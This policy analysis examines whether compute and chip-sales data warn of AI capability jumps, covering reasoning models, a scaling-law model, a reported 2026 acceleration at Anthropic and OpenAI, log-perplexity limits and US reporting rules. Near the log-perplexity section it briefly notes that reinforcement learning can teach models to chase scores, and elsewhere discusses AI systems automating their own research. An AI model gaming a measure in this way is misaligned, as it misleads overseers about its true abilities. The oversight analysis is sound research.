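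OpenAI hasn't said when it trained o1 or how many chips it used. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is better evidence of how little new hardware the change required. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. That 6.6-point gain came from further training of an existing model, and chip counts would not have predicted it.

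In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, the test of coding under tight limits mentioned in the first section. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This method favours curves that forecast well over those that merely fit past results.

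For the first three metrics, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the ECI, reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others gained 6. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

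The evidence for an acceleration is strong, but less general than it looks from three of the four metrics showing one. The mathematics index and the ECI share some tests, and all three metrics lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works especially well. Several upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the exact rate is uncertain. Developers also began to use more compute to run models at about the same time, so the cause is hard to isolate.

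None of this could have served as a warning, because an analyst can't fit a separate trend line for reasoning models until several exist, and the study appeared 19 months after o1-preview. Even in hindsight, the timing is unclear. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which looked for a single bend in each series, dated the bend to April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for the time horizon. The six-month gap between those dates is longer than the warning that quarterly chip data could be expected to give.

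Growth in chip sales was meanwhile slowing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 409% year on year in the quarter to January 2024 and 93% in the quarter to January 2025. The computing power sold each quarter was also growing much more slowly than in 2023. An observer who expected AI progress to speed up and slow down with chip sales would have predicted a slowdown in late 2024, but progress sped up.

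### Was the 2023 surge an early warning?

Someone who trusts compute data could reply that the surge of 2023 was the warning, and that capability rose after a delay. The dates fit this quite well. Models trained on chips delivered in mid-2023 would have been finished in early 2024 on the first section's schedule, and released that spring. The best ECI score hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, models without reasoning training gained 11 points. If the acceleration began in April 2024, Nvidia's results of August 2023 were a warning eight months in advance.

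It is hard to find where the extra chips made a difference, because the training runs behind the best models mostly didn't grow much. Most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The training compute of the very largest models was growing fivefold a year, which would be about 56-fold over that period, but those models often weren't the best.

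The chips may also have helped by letting developers run more experiments, which would explain why better methods arrived after the surge. But nobody knows in advance when an experiment will succeed, so the delay would have been impossible to predict. In August 2023, an observer would have had good reason to expect more capable models eventually, but no reason to expect them in spring 2024 rather than a year later.

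GPT-5 is an example of how far training compute and capability can diverge. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.6 on the ECI, about five points below o1, which was almost three months older. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly ten times. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training.

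OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, experiments and data. It also lacked the hardware to continue the old pattern with a run using 100 times GPT-4's compute. Transformer reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, while such a run would have needed some 800,000 H100s for months.

Data on individual clusters would not have solved the problem. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, eight times as many as GPT-4's cluster. Its size was public, so anyone ranking developers by their largest cluster would have expected xAI to pull ahead. But Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 146.9, about the same as OpenAI's o3 had in April.

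Total spending on research compute fits the history of capability jumps better than the size of individual training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for experiments and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If capability depends on total research compute, GPT-5's smaller final training run is not evidence against a link between compute and capability.

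### The argument for a proportional link

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the best argument for this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They observe that METR's time horizon grew at a constant exponential rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling every seven months, and that the compute OpenAI used for research and development also grew exponentially. They then ask what must be true if compute drives both the size of models and the discovery of better methods.

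Their model has four quantities. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation, borrowed from the economics of innovation, describes how experiments improve algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

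More experimental compute speeds up discovery, by an amount that depends on λ. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve. Both λ and β are positive.

The first equation implies that the time horizon's growth rate is

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. To find the growth of A, divide the second equation by A. The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiments grow fast enough for the top of this fraction to outpace the bottom, algorithms improve faster until the bottom catches up. The growth rate therefore settles at

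growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

While compute grows as fast as it has, this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiments also each keep a constant share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Research compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

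The paper's estimates are about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiplier is roughly 0.89. If a developer's research compute tripled every year, its time horizon would grow about 2.6-fold a year. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute were half that, compute would grow 1.7-fold a year and the time horizon 1.6-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates compute's effect. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between model size and data. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude but flattened somewhat at the top.

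The test is encouraging but limited, because it covers only two families and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### What a slowdown would do

A lasting change in growth has large effects because errors accumulate with every doubling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, gives an example. o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, AI would reach one-month tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release. If compute growth had halved from o1's release onward, that would take 9.6 years under the proportional rule.

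Whitfill and colleagues used a more realistic path for compute, based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach them at 80% reliability seven years later than in a simple extension of the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

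If returns to compute are diminishing, as the flattening in the test may indicate, the delays would be longer. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

In its original paper, METR expected a milder effect, because developers short of compute would invest more in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, developers can't fully compensate this way, because finding better algorithms also takes compute. With human labour added to the model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. That result assumes staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, so it could be wrong if developers hired much faster.

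The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without much more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins. In its paper, METR considered substantial automation of AI research likely once time horizons reached tens of hours. Excluding a software-only singularity is a serious omission for an early warning system, because a software-driven acceleration is the kind of jump chip data would be least likely to show.

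To keep the model simple, the researchers also leave out the delay between getting compute and having a better AI system, though they note that a delay must exist. An observer can use their equation to turn a forecast of compute growth into a forecast of capability growth, but not to work out how many months of warning a new delivery of chips provides.

Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. Researcher numbers, investment and compute all grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. A change in compute growth followed by a corresponding change in capability growth would be much better evidence that compute drives capability, but the years the paper covers don't include one.

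Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up in late 2024, which conflicts with the assumption of constant growth. Under the proportional rule, a 40% acceleration in the time horizon would require research compute to grow 40% faster too. OpenAI's total power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, which shows no such acceleration, although that capacity includes chips that serve users. Reasoning training seems to have raised capability by more than the growth of compute can explain.

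### Trend and timing

Compute totals are a reasonable guide to the long trend. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate over six years, and the experiments on model families support a causal link. World totals are a less reliable guide because developers' shares change. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than world sales of computing power.

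The data may be more useful for anticipating a slowdown than a jump. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying up to $1 billion of GPUs takes about half a year. At an assumed $12,000 per chip, GPT-4's cluster cost about $300 million, well within that range. Spending $10 billion to $30 billion requires very large data centres or power plants that take two to three years to build, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. If nobody is building enough of these facilities, an analyst can predict years ahead that compute growth will slow. Because larger clusters take longer to build, they should also give more notice of larger training runs than anyone had of GPT-4, provided that developers still need new clusters to make their models much better.

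Compute data have a poor record of predicting when capabilities will depart from trend. Nvidia's accounts contained no warning of GPT-4, and they showed slowing growth when reasoning models arrived. The one large alarm, in August 2023, was followed by a capability jump within 13 months but not within six, so whether it was a success or a false alarm depends on how long an observer was willing to wait.

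These two episodes are very little evidence for judging an indicator, especially since OpenAI began both and one may not have been a jump as measured by the ECI. An indicator that caught half of all jumps would still miss two in a row a quarter of the time. But the two misses are stronger evidence against the indicator than that calculation implies, because their causes are known. GPT-4's cluster was too small to affect the total, and reasoning training depended on a new method. Either could happen again, no matter how quickly the figures were published.

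## Compute data and the acceleration of 2026

Data on AI chips were much better in 2026 than in earlier years. AI progress also seems to have sped up that year, so 2026 is the best test so far of whether such data give early warning of capability jumps.

### What sped up

The most visible jump came in spring, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its time horizon at 50% reliability was about 87 hours by a rough extrapolation, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was roughly two months older. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken more than eight months. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert over 40 hours.

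Todd reports that Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its researchers. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6, though Anthropic suspected that the numbers for Mythos Preview would fall if staff discussed their answers further.

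The best evidence of a lasting change of pace comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered this estimate very uncertain, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

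The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that replots METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Six months at the new rate would put the best score about seven points above the old trend, well beyond the illustrative three-point margin in the first section.

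Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration was a return to normal.

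Outsiders also couldn't see Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. METR also had scores for internal models that finished training between July and October, and these don't fit that pattern. When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. A one-off step and a lasting change of pace lead to very different forecasts, and outsiders couldn't tell from public benchmark scores which had happened.

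The other evidence of an acceleration is OpenAI's record of log-perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before, though their fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. The change coincided with new abilities in mathematics. OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking results in the field once it upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

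But OpenAI's models show a break from trend in their loss, measured as log-perplexity, and not in two capability indices, the ECI and MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR research note of 5 December on this discrepancy. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, which would affect their test scores but not their loss. This is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports. Under the first section's rule, which relies on the ECI, OpenAI's acceleration would not count as a capability jump.

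### What the chip series showed

None of the main chip series showed a matching acceleration. The computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to the recent trend, and there were weak signs of a slowdown. Hyperscalers' capital spending was also growing at about its usual rate. Someone watching only these totals would have expected another ordinary year of AI progress, or a slightly slow one.

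People with better information also underestimated the change. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Chip data didn't correct expert judgement, but this doesn't show that the data are worse than expert judgement.

If compute had caused the whole acceleration, its growth should have sped up sharply. Under the proportional rule from the previous section, doubling the pace of capability gains would have required compute growth to rise from 2.5 times a year to 2.5², or about 6.3, times a year. World chip sales last grew that fast in 2023, and even Epoch AI's imprecise estimates clearly show that surge.

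Two other series did rise: the rental price of chips and the world's capacity for running AI agents. Customer demand probably explains much of the rise in rental prices. Agent capacity is a more interesting candidate for an early warning, because reinforcement learning and automated research both need it. But its increase came largely from a change of chip generation, and the index that showed it came out only in November.

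Anthropic's training runs were also too small to affect a world total. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. At the speed and duration assumed for GPT-4, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 35,000 H100e. That is 3% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and less than 0.2% of all the computing power sold by then. Mythos may have been an exception, but a run ten times as large would still have used less than 2% of the world's stock.

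### Competing explanations

OpenAI's acceleration may have been mostly delayed progress. In a forum comment, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then released a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026, just when its loss began to fall faster. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then scaled up quickly on computing capacity it had not yet fully used. gw considers this the default explanation.

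In a footnote, OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation. However, it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

A rough calculation shows why OpenAI may not have needed new chips. GPT-4's log-perplexity was about 0.91. Under the first section's illustrative scaling law, and with the lowest achievable loss set at zero, getting from there to 0.76 takes

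(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^(1/0.05) ≈ 37

times as much effective compute. Even with GPT-4's methods unchanged, a run that large would occupy about 290,000 H100e for 95 days. That is a sixth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The answer depends heavily on the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows. If it were 0.5, the same improvement would take about 9,000 times as much effective compute, and most of that would have to come from better methods. A surge in chip sales is a poor explanation whether the lowest loss is zero or 0.5. At zero, OpenAI already had the chips it needed, and at 0.5, no plausible surge would have been enough.

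Another possibility is that a few developers were taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power grew in line with spending, Anthropic's share of the world's stock was rising by about half each year. This gain would be too small to see in a world total, and Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the chips only ran to December 2025.

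A growing share of the world's chips may help explain why Anthropic's progress was fast, but it doesn't seem to explain why that progress became faster. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Extra compute for experiments could still have contributed, if METR's statement covers only the compute for training models.

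METR thinks AI itself was the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic by October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress was running at twice its old rate, it would have run at about 1.2 times that rate without AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

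Anthropic credited Mythos to human research, and Todd also thinks AI's help was probably too small to explain it. This is compatible with METR's conclusion because they concern different months. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew over time. Human researchers could have produced Mythos and then used it to develop its successors faster. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a new model has that effect, which would make it harder to tell how much of the progress in mid-2026 came from using Mythos.

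Chip totals would show very little of this. Automated research needs accelerators, but the models doing it write code and plan experiments, much as they do for paying customers, so the totals would not separate the two uses. Its results are also often better methods, which need no extra hardware. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If so, the capability gained from each chip was rising faster, and chip counts would have become a worse guide to capability during 2026.

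The chip data therefore best fit a mixed explanation, in which years of steady investment supplied the hardware and human research, increasingly helped by AI, determined when it led to more capable models. An observer in 2024 or 2025 could have seen the hardware accumulating, but the totals did not distinguish OpenAI's two years of disappointing pretraining from the months in which it recovered.

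### Doubts about the evidence

Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into the fragments a model predicts, may be the cause. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and log-perplexity depends on how text is divided. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out data to test on.

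The tokenizer can't easily explain a bend in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024, but it could have distorted the earlier slope and made the change look larger or smaller than it was. The choice of test data is a more serious concern. A model that trains on more or better code might improve more on OpenAI's codebase than at other things. OpenAI warns that the measure is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Thezvi doubts that the bend is an artefact. The mathematical results also suggest that something real changed, though they don't establish that it changed by a factor of seven.

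Outsiders can't check much of METR's study. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

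The redactions weaken the explanation of what caused the acceleration more than the description of its pace. METR published a chart of benchmark scores that included unreleased models, so readers could fit their own trend lines, as dprkay did. Readers have no comparable way to test the estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Figures from Anthropic's workplace are public but hard to interpret. Todd reports that in February 2026 its researchers put their productivity with Opus 4.6 at a median of twice what it would be without AI. The average for Mythos Preview was four times, and by October the figure for the newest internal model was about 12 times in informal polls on the company's messaging system. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's estimates for the whole company were also much lower than its employees' estimates for themselves.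 It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document that accompanied Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

Part of the gap is probably exaggeration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI systems as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

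Even if the answers are accurate, an individual's speed-up does not translate directly into faster progress for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish on a limited number of chips. The polls are therefore weak evidence about the size of the acceleration, and the smaller company-wide figures are consistent with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

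### Log-perplexity as an alternative signal

OpenAI published its record partly to persuade other developers to use log-perplexity as a shared measure. The company proposes common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. It expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

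Such a target is more useful for early warning than anything in the chip data. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At the pre-2026 rate of 0.022 a year, it would take roughly three years. A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, so on the first section's schedule, publishing it promptly would give at least two months' notice before the model's release. The actual record came out in November, nine months after the bend.

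Log-perplexity has a large blind spot, however. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, draws attention to GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss and very different abilities. IT之家 gives the figures that Kaplan compared:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss (log-perplexity) alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic rose from 130 to 140 on AECI with almost no change in loss. Like chip totals, loss would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models, but it did show OpenAI's change of pace in 2026, which chip totals did not.

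Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would give developers a reason to manipulate the measure or to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. These objections apply more to a limit than to a warning. Detecting a change still requires honest data over time, but developers have less reason to distort a number that doesn't restrict them.

Comparing companies is harder. Microsoft followed OpenAI by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying that the two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test data. Other developers may have to report bits per byte, a version of the measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and agree on new test data. Kaplan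 published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Until the companies share a test, the curves are mainly useful for comparing each company with its own past results.

### Company reports on research automation

Reports on how much AI speeds up research bear more directly on the probable cause of the current acceleration than chip data do. They would also help detect jumps that come from AI systems improving their own methods, which chip data are least likely to show, but the companies being monitored write these reports themselves.

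In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and Anthropic acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

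KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the August report had no way to know how close the judgment was, and learned of METR's disagreement only in November.

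Still, METR's study was faster and more specific than the chip data. It appeared a week after METR's staff finished their work at Anthropic, and it included a model that had completed training in September or October. Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's chips were more than eight months old when they came out. Kaplan proposes resident outside auditors, along with capability tests and tracking of research automation. Such auditors could shorten the delay further.

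Chip totals still have the clear advantage that outsiders can estimate them without a frontier developer's cooperation. Nvidia has to publish its accounts, and large data centres are visible from above. Nobody outside a developer can measure the loss of an unreleased model or the share of the developer's research that AI performs. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic chose to release their figures in late 2026, but those disclosures don't oblige them to publish later figures.

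## The United States' attempt at compulsory reporting

Governments can require companies to report figures they would rather keep private. The United States began to do this for AI on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of very large AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

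Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, this duty applied to clusters of machines in a single data centre, connected by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

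Developers had to report separately on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe current and planned training, say who held the finished model, and hand over the results of safety tests.

### How large a cluster had to be

The order didn't specify the precision at which to count operations, and the choice makes a large difference. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for calculations with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The threshold was therefore equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, 51,000 at 8-bit, or 25,000 at 8-bit with sparsity.

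The table compares some clusters from earlier sections with the threshold, using 16-bit speeds without sparsity. It assumes that Colossus held only H100s or chips of equal speed.

| Cluster | Operations per second | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (25,000 A100s) | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 8% |
| Llama 3 405B (16,000 H100s) | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 16% |
| One building at Abilene (127,000 H100e) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 126% |
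| xAI's Colossus (200,000 chips) | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 198% |

If the duty had existed in 2022, it would have given officials no notice of GPT-4. The training run was also too small to report, at about a fifth of the threshold for models.

The two thresholds don't quite match. At the speed and duration assumed for GPT-4, about 35,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could carry out a reportable training run on a cluster too small to report. The mismatch is less serious because the developer would still have had to report the run.

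By late 2026, the cluster threshold was low by the standards of large sites. A data centre full of Blackwell chips would reach it at 8-bit precision with about 42 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's satellite data has thin coverage below 100 megawatts, so compulsory reports could have filled part of that gap, at least within the United States.

### The 2024 proposal

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing the large clusters and training runs they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. A company with no further activity after its first report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so officials could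 tell whether it had nothing to report or had forgotten to report.

BIS proposed raising the minimum network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits a second and excluding sparsity, which would rule out the lowest reading of the threshold. It also proposed dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, which was sensible because developers can train a model across linked buildings. But BIS still didn't specify the precision, so companies could reasonably disagree about whether a cluster of 70,000 H100s counted.

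Another change in wording could have mattered more. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the proposed rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Read literally, the rule would have recorded only additions to the stock, so a company that already had a cluster and did not change it would have had nothing to report. To estimate the total, officials would have had to combine the reports with an earlier count and guess when old chips were retired.

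The proposed questions were also mostly about models. BIS listed four topics its questions had to cover: training activities, control of the finished model, safety tests, and other safety or national security matters. None explicitly included a cluster's location or capacity, the two facts the order had singled out. BIS could have added them, since the list was a minimum. It could also have asked who was renting each cluster, which would have mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their chips.

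The proposal's best feature was that companies would report their plans. Officials would have learned of most planned clusters three to six months before delivery. For example, a company expecting a cluster on 14 October would have had to report it by 15 April, while one expecting it on 16 October could have waited until 15 July. On the first section's illustrative schedule, a developer finishes a model seven months after delivery, so the total warning would have been 10 to 13 months. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of chip sales gave about two and a half months.

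Officials would also have learned of planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If pretraining takes three months and the later stages take two, they would have known about a run 8 to 11 months before the model was finished. No public data series identifies a particular run before it starts.

These figures depend on companies knowing their plans six months ahead and keeping to them. Amazon's New Carlisle campus reached its expected capacity four months late, so a report of the original plan would have been four months off, though quarterly updates would have corrected it. Satellite images of the largest sites, such as Abilene, can also show construction earlier than the reports would have, but they don't give a reliable opening date.

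### Arguments over the thresholds

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies, which is little work for firms that spend billions of dollars on data centres.

BIS justified the rule mainly as a matter of military supply. It wanted to know how many American companies were building very capable models or had the hardware to build them, whether the armed forces and their suppliers could rely on those models, and what adversaries might do with similar ones. It proposed quarterly reports to balance the need for timely information against the burden on companies. The reports could also have given early warning of capability jumps, although that wasn't their stated purpose.

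One critic, the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the rule's use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). Later evidence supports that objection. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a developer could have made much of that year's progress without reporting any training runs. BIS had expected to update the thresholds, but mainly as computing power grew. It would need to raise a threshold as clusters grew to keep the number of reports manageable, but lower it as methods improved.

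The objection is weaker for clusters. Training compute is often a poor proxy for how capable or dangerous a model is, whereas a threshold on cluster size only has to identify who has a lot of computing power, which it does by definition.

### What the government collected

Without waiting for the rule, Commerce sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by the order. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS received information in response. But the survey was aimed at model developers, so it may have missed companies that only rent out chips.

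Outsiders learned almost nothing from the survey that they couldn't have looked up. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. The notice doesn't give the number of clusters or their total capacity. The closest thing to a result is the estimate of zero to 15 companies, which is vague for an agency that had surveyed the industry seven months earlier. BIS also stated that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but its source was Epoch AI's public tracking.

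*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy archive AGORA, listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began. Commerce does not appear to have published any totals from the survey since.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but not the legal power to do so, which comes from the Defense Production Act. A later president could restart the survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force. The episode is a poor test of whether compulsory reporting works, because it lasted long enough for only one survey and a warning system needs a series of them.

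### Foreign customers of American clouds

The 2023 order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. Until Commerce chose other criteria, a model met this description if its training run used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. Cloud companies would have had to identify the customer and disclose the run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to supply the same information through their American provider.

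Resellers would also have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep records of their names, addresses, payment methods and the IP addresses they connected from. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

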